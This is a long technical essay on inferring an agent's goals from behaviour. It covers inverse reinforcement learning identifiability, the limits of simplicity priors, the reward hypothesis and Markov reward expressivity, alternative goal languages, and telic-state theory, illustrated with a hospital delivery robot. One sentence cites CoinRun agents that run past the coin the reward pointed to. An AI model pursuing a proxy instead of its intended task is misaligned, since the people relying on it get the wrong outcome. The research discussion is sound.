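Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to recover a reward function from behaviour. They usually avoid part of the problem by taking the environment as given and assuming a specific link between reward and behaviour. They may assume the agent is optimal, or that it is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning it makes mistakes at random but makes worse ones less often.

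Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains undetermined even if the assumption is correct. Observing which actions are optimal lets us infer which policies are best in that environment, but almost never how the others compare. For example, one policy is to look and then enter the left room whatever the sensor shows. This policy is worth −2 to a robot that wants the patient, which would do better to enter without looking. To a robot that wants the indicated room, it is worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, which is better than not looking. Both robots have the same optimal policy, so observing it does not reveal this difference.

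We can sometimes learn more from an agent's mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines how its reward function ranks all policies in the environment. Going against the sensor after a reading lowers the robot's expected reward by 12 if it wants the patient but only by 6 if it wants the indicated room, so the patient-seeking robot should make this mistake less often. If we give the room-seeking robot a penalty of 6 for entering the room that the sensor did not indicate, every choice has the same expected reward for both robots, and they make the same mistakes equally often. Their reward functions then differ only in how they divide the same average reward between finding the patient and finding an empty room. Skalse and Abate also prove that we cannot detect a difference of this kind from either optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

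The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose the robot knows that its sensor has been replaced with one that is right only 55% of the time. Looking and following is now worth 5.5 − 4.5 − 2 = −1 to a robot that wants to reach the patient, so it should stop looking. A robot that wants to reach the indicated room still expects 4 and should continue. Skalse and Abate prove in general that, if the transition probabilities change at all, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may lead to the wrong policy. Their theorem concerns the worst of the reward functions that fit, and does not establish how often a method would choose a bad one. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who found that observing an agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

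All this depends on having the right behavioural model. If we only want to recover the best policies, the Boltzmann model still works for any agent that takes the optimal actions most often, whatever mistakes it makes. An agent with a false belief may not take the optimal actions most often. If the robot trusted its rewired sensor and we used the sensor's true reliability, we would conclude that the robot wanted the empty room.

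These methods are harder to extend to POMDPs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes cases in which the demonstrator has a partial view from cases in which the learner sees only part of the demonstration, for instance because its view is blocked. Most methods also have to compute an optimal policy for a given reward function, which Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) describe as computationally intractable in POMDPs in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. They add that methods need excessive amounts of data when the expert and learner have different information. Because of this, they also give their algorithm a description of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen eventually, always or never. The algorithm then learned reward functions in POMDPs with tens of thousands of states. Since the description supplies part of the goal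 in advance, this result does not show that the algorithm could have learned the reward functions from behaviour alone.

A difference in behaviour does not imply a difference in goals either. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) points out that a learner may know the expert's reward function and still behave differently from the expert because it has less information. McGregor and colleagues know of no method that tries to infer the entire combination of beliefs and goals from a policy alone, and they expect the computation would be infeasible.

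### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. "The robot wants the patient" seems simpler than "the robot distrusts its sensor and is looking for empty rooms". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how far simplicity can help in choosing between such explanations.

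They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such degenerate pairs:

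- an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for every other
- an "anti-greedy" planner, which minimises immediate reward, with the greedy planner's reward function made negative

The complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a short program produces the true pair, we can add a few instructions that make it compute the policy and then output one of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the true pair, and they may be simpler. We can also take any pair that fits the policy and reverse the signs of the reward function and of the planner's response to it. The new pair fits equally well and is about as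 simple, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that competently pursues something from one that just as consistently defeats its own purposes.

The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and the true pair would be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived one, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language in which the few extra instructions are short. They also conjecture that the true pair for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how each bias affects each decision. This is less plausible for a simple robot. If engineers wrote the robot's planner, they can read it instead of inferring it.

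For the delivery robot, choosing the simplest account may give the wrong answer. A reward for doing what the policy does needs only three entries, one for each rule, while the account in which the robot wants the patient needs a prior probability, a sensor reliability and several rewards. The account in which it wants the empty room only swaps two names, so it is exactly as complicated as the one with the patient. Preferring simplicity does help us avoid needless exceptions, such as supposing that the robot wants the patient on weekdays and the empty room on Sundays when we have never watched it on a Sunday.

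Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Observing more behaviour cannot supply the assumptions, because an observer who knows the agent's complete policy can already predict everything it will do and would learn nothing more by watching it.

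### What internal states add

An agent's internal states can rule out interpretations that its behaviour allows. Suppose a robot's sensor gives clear readings, which are right 95% of the time, and faint ones, which are right 80% of the time. The robot enters the indicated room after either, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it takes clear readings to be more reliable. If its internal state is the same after a clear left reading as after a faint one, no map from internal states to beliefs can assign both 0.95 and 0.8 to that state. On Biehl and Virgo's definition, we then can't say that the robot distinguishes the two kinds of reading. If the states differ, the definition allows us to say this but doesn't require it.

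But inspecting an internal state does not show which belief it represents. If the robot has separate states for clear and faint left readings, we can map them to beliefs of 0.95 and 0.8 that the patient is on the left, or to beliefs of 0.05 and 0.2. Both mappings fit the robot's behaviour if we pair them with opposite goals. An investigator could choose between them by finding out what the states correlate with in the world. In the normal robot, "seen left" usually occurs when the patient is on the left, which suggests that the robot wants the patient. In the robot with the rewired sensor, the same state usually occurs when the patient is on the right, so present correlations would suggest that it wants the empty room. If the investigator instead uses the correlations that held during training, before the sensor was rewired, she will conclude that both robots want the patient.

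## What a numerical reward can and cannot say about a goal

Every goal considered so far for the delivery robot has been a set of numbers, such as +10 for the patient's room, −10 for the empty room and −2 for looking. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If he is right, an investigator can describe any agent's goal with a reward function alone. Otherwise, there are some goals that no reward function can describe.

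### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They borrow a distinction from linguistics, where an active sentence and its passive version differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, the form of a goal consists of the rewards and the rule for adding them up, usually a discounted sum averaged over possible outcomes. The goal's meaning is the ranking of policies that results. Doubling all the delivery robot's rewards leaves this ranking unchanged, so the goal keeps the same meaning.

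Adding intermediate rewards needs more care. Suppose a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours also rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. She could then keep collecting the extra reward by alternating slow and fast days. To prevent this, she must also penalise herself for slowing down. Abel and Ho cite a proof by Ng and colleagues that intermediate rewards may change the best behaviour unless gains and losses balance in this way.

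Two goals can have the same meaning in this sense even though they concern different things. For example, a reward of +6 for following the sensor and −6 for going against it ranks all policies in the same order as the rewards for finding the patient, as long as the sensor stays 80% reliable.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer, Alice, can convey to a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They restricted her to *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step. Alice's task may be an ordering of policies, an ordering of sequences of states and actions, or a set of acceptable policies that must all earn more reward than the unacceptable ones. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

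The smallest case has two states and two actions. To adapt it to the delivery robot, suppose the robot goes back and forth through two doorways, A and B, and can keep left or right in each. The staff don't mind which side it chooses, but they want it to choose the same side in both doorways so that they know where to expect it. Let A_L and A_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in doorway A, and B_L and B_R the same for doorway B.

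| Side in A, side in B | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | yes | A_L + B_L |
| right, right | yes | A_R + B_R |
| left, right | no | A_L + B_R |
| right, left | no | A_R + B_L |

No choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones, because the totals for each pair of policies add up to the same sum, A_L + A_R + B_L + B_R. For example, if Alice gives a reward of 1 for each doorway in which the robot keeps left, left-left earns 2 but right-right earns 0, which is less than the 1 that each mixed policy earns. If she gives the same reward for everything, all four policies tie. Discounting only multiplies B's rewards by a constant, so the argument still holds.

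Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must take *different* actions in the two states. They also mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward can't express such tasks because the value it assigns to keeping left in B doesn't depend on what the robot did in A.

If right-right is the only policy Alice finds unacceptable, she can rank it last by giving a reward of 1 for each left. But if she also wants the other three policies to be equally good, she has to make left and right equally valuable in each doorway, and right-right then ties with the rest.

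Some finite environments contain no inexpressible task. In an environment with one state, a policy is a choice of action, so Alice can reward exactly the actions she accepts. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the theorem when they restate it as though every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. Still, such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

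### Five conditions for a Markov reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. Their agent sees only observations, as in a POMDP, and its history is the sequence of its observations and actions. They define a goal as a preference among probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if we prefer the distribution it produces at every history length from some point onwards.

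Four of their conditions are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under risk:

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, we prefer one of them or find them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
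- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a preference satisfies these axioms, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history and ranks gambles by their average utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, though this reward may depend on the entire history.

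For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be one step of experience, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A mean t followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. In plain words, an earlier experience may reduce how much the difference between two futures matters, but it may not reverse which future is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if we can represent it by a Markov reward r and a discount γ that may vary from step to step:

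u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The doorway task violates the fifth axiom, which doesn't allow the robot's choice in doorway A to reverse the preference in doorway B. In this task, the better side in B is whichever side the robot kept to in A.

### What a person gives up by rejecting an axiom

Anyone who rejects one of the axioms loses the guarantee of a Markov reward, but the other consequences depend on which axiom she rejects. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values, such as happiness and justice, that we may be unable to compare. Someone who rejects Completeness can accept that, but her goal may then not determine what she should do when she has to choose between the two. Rejecting Transitivity is worse, because she may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then every option is worse than some other and there is nothing to maximise. Bowling and colleagues think no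 coherent goal can contain such a cycle.

People have better reasons to reject Independence. Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast, which is worth 10 but has a 20% chance of a collision, or drive slowly, which is worth 5 and is safe. The hospital allows at most a 10% chance of a collision, so it prefers the slow plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all, and staying in is worth 0. Going out fast on heads is worth 5 on average with a 10% chance of a collision, which the hospital allows, while going out slowly on heads is worth only 2.5. The hospital now prefers the fast plan, which violates Independence because we mixed both plans with the same alternative. A hospital that keeps this rule cannot judge a drive on its own, because the right speed depends on how likely the robot was to stay in.

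The same rule breaks Continuity. Tossing a coin between the fast and slow plans is worth 7.5 and just meets the limit, so it is better than the slow plan, which is better than the fast one. But any gamble between that coin toss and the fast plan exceeds the limit, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the slow plan. By rejecting Continuity, the hospital accepts that no gain in speed can make up for exceeding the risk limit, even slightly.

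Someone who rejects only the fifth axiom can still rank everything by expected utility, but the reward may have to depend on the past. In the doorway task, if the state at B records which side the robot took at A, Alice can reward the robot for taking the same side at B.

Representing some attitudes to risk also requires memory of past rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. We can represent this preference by taking the square root of the total reward, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curved function of the total for every sequence of states and actions. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend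 on how much reward the agent has already collected. If we add the running total to the state, we can reward each step by how much it raises the square root of that total.

However, a reward cannot represent preferences that violate Independence, even if it depends on the whole history. The value of a gamble between two plans is still the average of their values, weighted by probability, so mixing each plan with the same third plan in the same proportion never reverses their order.

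### Biological drives and the limits of one number

A fixed formula can combine an animal's drives for food, water, warmth and much else into one number. If the relative importance of the drives changes with the circumstances, we can include the circumstances in the state. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede that having many drives is not the problem with using a single number as the reward.

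They argue that drives are hard to reduce because of their form. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so an animal needs *enough* water, not as much as possible. A goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget" is a constraint like the hospital's limit on collisions, and can violate Independence and Continuity in the same way. The best policy may also have to randomise, as the hospital's does by tossing a coin between driving fast and driving slowly. In an MDP, however, any Markov reward has at least one best policy that does not randomise. Setting a penalty for collisions does not solve the hospital's problem either. With a penalty of 25, driving fast, driving slowly and tossing a coin are all worth 5, so maximising the reward does not rule out the plan that is too dangerous.

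Hamidi and Deacon are right about limits on *expected* risk, but a lethal limit does not have to take that form. If an animal dies when its water falls too low, we can add its water level to the state and let death end all future reward. An animal that maximises this reward will avoid thirst without any separate constraint, and will accept a small risk of death if enough food is at stake. To show that no reward could describe a real animal, we would need evidence that it keeps its risk within a fixed limit, however much food it could gain by exceeding it.

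Their second argument is that evolution violates Completeness, because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, cannot be ranked against each other. This is a less persuasive objection to reward functions for individual agents, because the axiom requires a grasshopper to compare its own prospects, not to compare itself with grass.

### Other languages for goals

The form of a goal matters even when several forms have the same meaning, because some are easier to combine or plan with. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned one route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another route to the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals before planning, it can collect all three.

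The doorway task allows a direct comparison of several goal languages:

| Goal language | The doorway task | Planning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Markov reward | impossible without added state | standard methods | numbers that make sense only together |
| Several separate rewards | two totals, neither of which may fall below zero | often needs special methods | shows which concerns compete |
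| Reward machine | remembers the side in A and rewards a match in B | standard methods, once its memory is part of the state | shows the stages of the task |
| Temporal logic | "always left, or always right" | usually requires translation into an automaton | close to an ordinary sentence |
| Reward-producing program | code that compares the two sides | depends on the program | depends on the program |

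Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering of policies based on several objectives only if it is a weighted sum of the objectives' separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes rules such as "safety first, then speed" or "judge each policy by its worst score". Keeping the rewards separate makes more tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. Two rewards are enough to express the doorway task. The first gives −1 for keeping left in A and +1 for keeping left in B, and the second reverses these signs. If the robot keeps to the same side in both doorways, both totals are 0, and if it switches sides, one of them is −1.

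A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and determines the reward accordingly. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes an agent that sees an image of a grid. The image shows whether the agent is standing on an item, but not which items it has already visited. The machine's state records the missing information, so adding it to the image gives the agent a Markov description of the task. Designers can therefore add only the memory the task needs, instead of the whole history. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that tasks whose reward depends on past events may be the norm in practice, and presents an algorithm that learns the machine by experimenting.

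In linear temporal logic, a designer writes a condition on the whole sequence of events. We can then rank policies by the probability that they satisfy it, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this logic as more concise and intuitive than reward machines, because a formula describes what should happen rather than how to reward it. The logic can also express conditions on infinite sequences, such as "keep returning to both wards forever", which ordinary reward machines cannot. But a formula that is either true or false does not specify how much a late delivery matters compared with a flat battery. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines the two approaches so that designers can use both numerical rewards and conditions on infinite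 sequences.

Neither linear temporal logic nor an ordinary reward deals well with what an agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be *able* to return to its starting point. If the agent is a robot in a building, a designer who knows the building can list the places from which the robot could not return and penalise it for entering them. That list would be wrong in another building, even though the instruction would be the same.

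Programs are the most flexible of these languages. Abel and Ho cite a proposal by Davidson and colleagues to treat goals as programs that produce rewards, and note that such programs can express conditions on time and build complex goals from simpler ones. However, a planner cannot rely on arbitrary code having any useful structure. Goals can also be represented without numbers, by grouping together experiences that serve a goal equally well, as in the theory of telic states.

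### From expressible goals to intentions

A reward function can fit an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't represent that reward or intend to get it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that any deterministic policy without memory is optimal for a reward of +1 for doing what the policy does and −1 for doing anything else. Such a reward function exists for a thermostat, and for a robot whose engineer wrote its three rules. Armstrong and Mindermann paired almost the same reward with their greedy planner.

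Skalse and Abate avoid this triviality by requiring a reward to put *all* policies in the right order. This makes sense for a designer, who needs to know which imperfect policies are better than others. But an agent that simply follows one policy need not have any preference among the rest.

The lack of a Markov reward also does not show that an agent lacks an intention. The delivery robot might keep to one side in both doorways so that the staff can predict where it will be. In Ward and colleagues' causal models, utility can depend on both choices together, so the robot's consistency could qualify as intended under their test. Similarly, Bratman's planning agents may intend to write a letter today even if they cannot compare justice with happiness.

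Abel and colleagues treat reward as Alice's way of conveying a task to Bob, rather than as the task itself. Their theorem shows that there are tasks she cannot convey with a Markov reward, but it does not address what Bob will learn to pursue. In CoinRun, for example, the reward did express the task of getting the coin, but the agents still ran past the coin.

Sutton may not have meant his hypothesis as a claim about what agents represent. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. Abel and Ho require more, since they regard goals as cognitive states that combine with what an agent knows about the world. Psychologists look for such states in rats by moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing the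 water and not just following a habit. A nurse's report could test the delivery robot in the same way. We cannot infer whether the robot would pass from a reward function that fits its past behaviour.

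## Goals as ways of sorting experience into states

A designer usually has to decide what an agent's states are before she can write its reward function. For a chess program, she lists the positions of the pieces and whose turn it is. For the delivery robot, we listed the patient's room. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) proposes the reverse, starting from an agent's goal and deriving its states from that.

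Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that no one gives an animal a list of states, and that what it should notice depends on what it is trying to do. Someone crossing a busy road has to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi has to notice which taxis are free. This idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that cups have nothing fundamental in common and that we group them together because any of them will do when we want a drink.

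### Experiences, goals and telic states

Amir and colleagues call a finite sequence of observations and actions an *experience*:

h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

On one run, for example, the delivery robot looks, sees the sensor point left, enters the left room and finds the patient. The same policy may lead to a different experience on the next run, so the theory uses probability distributions over experiences. Under the policy of looking and following the sensor, experiences that end with the robot finding the patient have a total probability of 0.8.

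A goal g is a preference ordering of these distributions, which is the definition that Bowling and colleagues used. Two distributions A and B are equivalent, written A ~ B, if each is at least as good as the other. A *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) is a set of distributions that are all equivalent to one another:

S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

Here Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over finite experiences, and dividing it by ~_g sorts them into classes of equivalent distributions. If you only want to reach the park, all six routes from your home belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to one state and the rest to another.

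Suppose the hospital cares only that the delivery robot succeeds at least 75% of the time. This goal has two telic states, one for distributions that meet the target and one for those that fall short. The table also gives the expected reward under the robot's original reward function. In the third row, the robot skips the look and follows a nurse whose directions are right 70% of the time.

| What the robot does | Success | Expected reward | At least 75%? |
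|---|---|---|---|
| looks and follows the sensor | 80% | 4 | yes |
| enters without looking | 50% | 0 | no |
| follows the nurse | 70% | 4 | no |
| looks and goes against the sensor | 20% | −8 | no |

With the 75% goal, the last three rows belong to the same telic state. If the goal is to maximise the original reward, following the sensor and following the nurse share a state because both are worth 4. The other two rows each have a separate state. A single numerical reward cannot express the 75% goal exactly, because any reward that makes 80% success better than 50% also makes 80% better than 76%.

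Goals can also concern the order of events. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in a longer version of *States as goal-directed concepts*, suggest that people who play sports or make art may want a certain flow of actions and results more than any one result. To represent such a goal, they count how often each action follows each observation and how often each observation follows each action, and give each pair a weight.

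Sorting distributions into separate classes requires transitive preferences, but people sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Amir and colleagues reply that people judge a distribution from a few samples, so an unlucky sample can reverse a choice. That could explain an occasional reversal, but hardly a cycle that someone repeats reliably.

### How an agent learns to reach a telic state

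The probability of an experience depends on the environment, e, which determines the observations, and on the policy, π, which determines the actions:

P_π(h) = Π e(oᵢ | everything before oᵢ) π(aᵢ | everything before aᵢ)

The product runs over all the steps of the experience. If the environment stays the same, each policy produces one distribution and therefore belongs to one telic state. An agent whose policy belongs to the wrong state needs a measure of how far it is from the right one. Amir and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

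D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(h) log [P(h) / Q(h)]

The divergence is 0 if P and Q are the same and large if P often produces experiences that are rare under Q. The *telic distance* from a policy to a telic state S is the smallest divergence D(P ‖ P_π) over all distributions P in S. The distribution that achieves this minimum, P*, differs least from what the agent already does and is called the *information projection* of P_π onto S.

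If the delivery robot always enters the left room without looking, it succeeds half the time. The nearest distribution that meets the target has the robot entering the left room just as often but succeeding 75% of the time. The telic distance is

0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.13 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

This number measures how quickly the probability of succeeding by luck falls over repeated trials. Suppose the robot enters blind N times. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that it succeeds in at least 75% of these runs shrinks roughly like e^(−0.13N) when N is large, so each additional run multiplies the probability by about 0.88. The theorem gives only the rate of decline, and the exact probabilities are somewhat lower than the formula suggests, at about 2% for 20 runs, 0.1% for 40 runs and less than one in three million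 for 100 runs.

To reduce the telic distance, the agent adjusts the parameters θ of its policy in small steps of size η:

θ_new = θ − η ∇_θ D(P* ‖ P_πθ)

The gradient ∇_θ gives the change in the divergence as θ changes. Suppose θ is the probability that the robot looks and follows the sensor, and that it otherwise enters the left room blind. With θ = 0.5, it succeeds in 65% of runs. To get the projection, we multiply the probability of every successful experience by 0.75/0.65 and that of every failure by 0.25/0.35. Looking leads to success more often than entering blind does, so its share rises from 50% to about 53%. The update moves θ towards this new share, and the agent then calculates a new projection. The updates stop when θ is 5/6 and the robot succeeds exactly 75% of the time. They don't continue to 80% because the agent has already reached the desired telic state.

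A robot that never looks would not improve. Its projection contains only experiences of entering without looking, so matching the projection would not lead it to try looking. No policy could produce that projection, since the patient is in the left room only half the time. A small telic distance therefore doesn't mean that a small change in policy will be enough, and the agent still has to explore.

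Amir and colleagues work out the same rule for an agent that chooses between two levers and has the goal of winning a certain number of times. Its best policy pulls each lever as often as the projection does. They compare this to *probability matching*, people's habit of choosing an option about as often as it succeeds. The resemblance is loose, because the rule settles on whatever mixture gives the desired rate of success. The robot's choice, for example, is equivalent to one between levers that win 80% and 50% of the time. If its goal were to succeed every time, repeated updates would lead it to always choose the better lever.

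### Fewer states or smaller steps

Two policies almost never have exactly the same success rate. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, therefore treat distributions as equivalent if their probabilities of a desired result differ by no more than a sensitivity ε. If ε is 0.1, success rates of 50% and 58% are equivalent, as are 58% and 66%, but 50% and 66% are not, so the rule does not sort distributions into separate states. Fixed bands of probability would, and the simulation described below in effect uses them.

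They also assume that an agent can change its policy by only a limited amount at a time. A set of telic states is *telic-controllable* if an agent starting from a default policy can reach every state in the set through a finite number of changes, each with a KL divergence of at most δ. Suppose the delivery robot looks in one run out of ten by default and δ is 0.5 nats. To meet the 75% target, it must look in five runs out of six, and changing to that policy in one step would have a divergence of 1.49 nats. But it could first change to looking 49% of the time, which has a divergence of 0.49 nats and raises its success rate to about 65%. The remaining change would then have a divergence of only 0.26 nats.

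When an agent cannot reach a telic state, Amir and colleagues' algorithm adds an intermediate one. It finds the projection onto the unreachable state and mixes this with the default distribution, using as much of the projection as δ allows. Distributions close to the mixture become the new telic state, which the agent ranks between the other two. The new state may also be unreachable, because there may be no policy that can produce the projection.

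Read literally, the definition of controllability makes the intermediate state unnecessary, because it allows changes that stay within one telic state. The robot could go from 53% success to 65% and then to 75% without treating the first two as different. The algorithm's search is stricter and continues only from a change that leads to a new telic state. This seems closer to the intended meaning, since an agent that regards 53% and 65% as equally good doesn't prefer the 65% policy to the 53% one.

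An agent with a few broad telic states has little to keep track of, but may need a large change in policy to get from one to the next. An agent with many narrow states can move between them with smaller policy changes, but has to distinguish more kinds of experience.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated walker that starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. Its policy consists of the mean and standard deviation of a step. Its goal is to end up between 1 and 3 and to avoid the region between −3 and −1. With ε at 0.1, there are three telic states. In one, the walker is at least 10 percentage points more likely to reach the good region than the bad one. In another, the reverse is true, and in the third, the two probabilities differ by less than 10 points. The default policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 1 bit per step.

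They report that the walker could reach all three states at first. When they moved the centre of the good region from 2 to 2.5, the walker could no longer reach the corresponding state. The algorithm inserted an intermediate state, and once the walker had adopted a policy from that state, it could reach the good state again.

However, the published numbers are inconsistent. The intermediate policy has a mean step of 1.37, which would take the walker to about 41 after 30 steps, far beyond the target. The paper's formulas also imply that the target should have stayed within reach after it was moved. A policy with a mean step of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.5 favours the new target by about 21 percentage points and requires less than half a bit per step. The simulation illustrates what the algorithm is supposed to do, but it is poor evidence that the algorithm was needed or that it worked.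 The 2025 paper presents the same simulation.

### Inferring the goals of rats

The only animal data come from a task in which a smell indicated to a rat whether sugary liquid was available in the left well, the right well or either. In each block of trials, one well gave the liquid sooner than the other, or gave more of it. Nothing signalled which well was better, and the arrangement changed between blocks.

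Amir and colleagues simplified the theory by scoring individual experiences instead of distributions:

g(h) = [β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left)] / N

The brackets contain the number of large minus small amounts of liquid, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices, and N is the length of the experience. For each rat, they chose the weights β, with squares summing to 1, that gave its behaviour the highest score. They treated these weights as the rat's goal and grouped experiences of equal length and score into one telic state. For comparison, they fitted weights to simulated rats that received the same smells but chose left or right at random.

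The real rats had significantly larger weights for big amounts and short delays, but not for the right-hand side. Their scores were also higher than those of the simulated rats (p < 0.0001). In the earlier version of the study, Amir and colleagues found no such advantage when they replaced the fitted weights with random ones. One rat reacted more slowly in higher telic states, although its reaction times had no consistent relation to how many trials it had done.

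This is a limited way of inferring a goal. Because the score adds up weighted differences, the best weights are the average differences, rescaled. A rat with average differences of 0.3 for amount, 0.4 for delay and 0 for side gets weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The fitted goal therefore restates what the rat got more of. The comparison with random choice does show that the rats' choices brought them more of the large and early rewards. But the method takes no account of mistaken beliefs, so anyone applying it to the delivery robot with the rewired sensor would conclude that the robot wanted empty rooms.

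### Distinctions for judging and distinctions for acting

If we knew an agent's telic states, we would know which differences don't matter to its goal. A robot with the 75% goal gains nothing by improving from 75% to 95% or by using less battery charge. Its behaviour could reflect this, because it can skip looking in one run out of six, whereas a robot that maximises the original reward always looks.

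However, telic states don't distinguish means from side effects. With the 75% goal, two policies with the same success rate belong to the same telic state, even if they differ in how often they look (a means) and how much battery charge they use (a side effect).

An agent may also need to distinguish experiences that are equivalent under its goal. The robot is equally likely to succeed after either sensor reading, but it has to act differently after each. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose its actions from an estimate of its current telic state, without remembering its whole experience. They accept that the estimate discards information and may not be optimal. A robot that relied on this estimate alone would treat both readings alike and find the patient only half the time, whereas a belief state keeps the readings apart. Telic states therefore seem better suited to comparing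 whole policies than to replacing the agent's memory of what it has seen.

The formula for the estimate needs a further restriction on which distributions are allowed. It selects the distribution that makes the agent's experience so far most probable, and if any distribution is allowed, this is always the one that makes that experience certain.

### What the theory takes as given

The theory needs lists of possible observations and actions, though not a list of true states. Amir and colleagues admit that this shifts the burden of explanation from states to observations and actions, and they suggest that goals shape perception and action too. In the rat study, the researchers chose seven observations and three actions. If a rat cared about anything outside these lists, the telic states could not reflect it.

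An agent also must know its environment well enough to predict which experiences its policy will produce. The robot with the rewired sensor would wrongly place its own policy in the desired telic state. Amir and colleagues say that a telic representation need not approximate a true model of the world, but they assume that the agent has a model of its environment, usually an imperfect one. *General agents need world models* (2025) argues formally that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. If that is right, such an agent would need both telic states and a predictive model.

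Amir and colleagues predict that agents with telic states would learn faster when they have to visit several places in order and within time limits. They argue that the number of ordinary Markov states would have to grow exponentially to record which places the agent had visited and when. They have not tested this prediction, and the comparison is not entirely fair, because if the order is fixed, a reward machine with a counter and a timer can record the agent's progress with far fewer states. They also expect experiences that serve a goal equally well to produce similar brain activity at higher levels of processing. They cite a recent study of the human brain that fits this expectation, but describe their predictions about the brain as speculative.

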